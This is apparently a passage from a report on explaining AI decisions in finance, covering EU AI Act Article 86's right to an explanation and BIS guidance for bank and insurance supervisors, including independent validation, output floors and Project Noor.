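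Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including most that assess creditworthiness, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which quotes the article, the deployer must explain clearly what part the system played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. The same work warns, citing Edwards and Veale, that even an accurate attribution is not meaningful to someone who can't use it to contest or correct the decision.

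The date from which Article 86 applies is debatable. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 gives the affected person a right that is separate from those duties, so it may already apply. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and before December 2027 a bank could dispute whether its model legally counts as one.

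### Financial supervisors

A financial supervisor can demand access that an individual applicant will never get. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) review what supervisors ask of banks and insurers. They warn that existing explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. Few national authorities have issued specific guidance on managing model risk, and much of that guidance may predate advanced AI.

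The guidance they reviewed requires a model to be validated by people who did not develop it. This only partly removes the conflict of interest, because the developers and validators may work for the same bank. The paper summarises international guidance for insurance supervisors, which suggests that they could allow a complex model if the insurer also uses a tool such as Shapley values or LIME. It adds that supervisors should recognise the limits of these tools, and that insurers could consider a simpler model where the risks are high.

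Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more willing than Bordt and colleagues to accept a black box. They would let a bank use a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. For a model that calculates how much capital the bank must hold against losses, one such safeguard is an output floor, which sets a minimum for the calculated amount. A floor limits what the bank can gain from a model that understates risk, even if nobody can explain the model.

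The BIS is also working on tools that don't depend on a bank's own account of its model. *Project Noor*, a collaboration with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, aims to build a prototype that lets supervisors check a model's transparency, fairness and robustness themselves. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in August 2025. The tools will combine explanation methods with risk analysis, so supervisors will still have to choose settings and background data, but they won't have to rely on the bank's choices.
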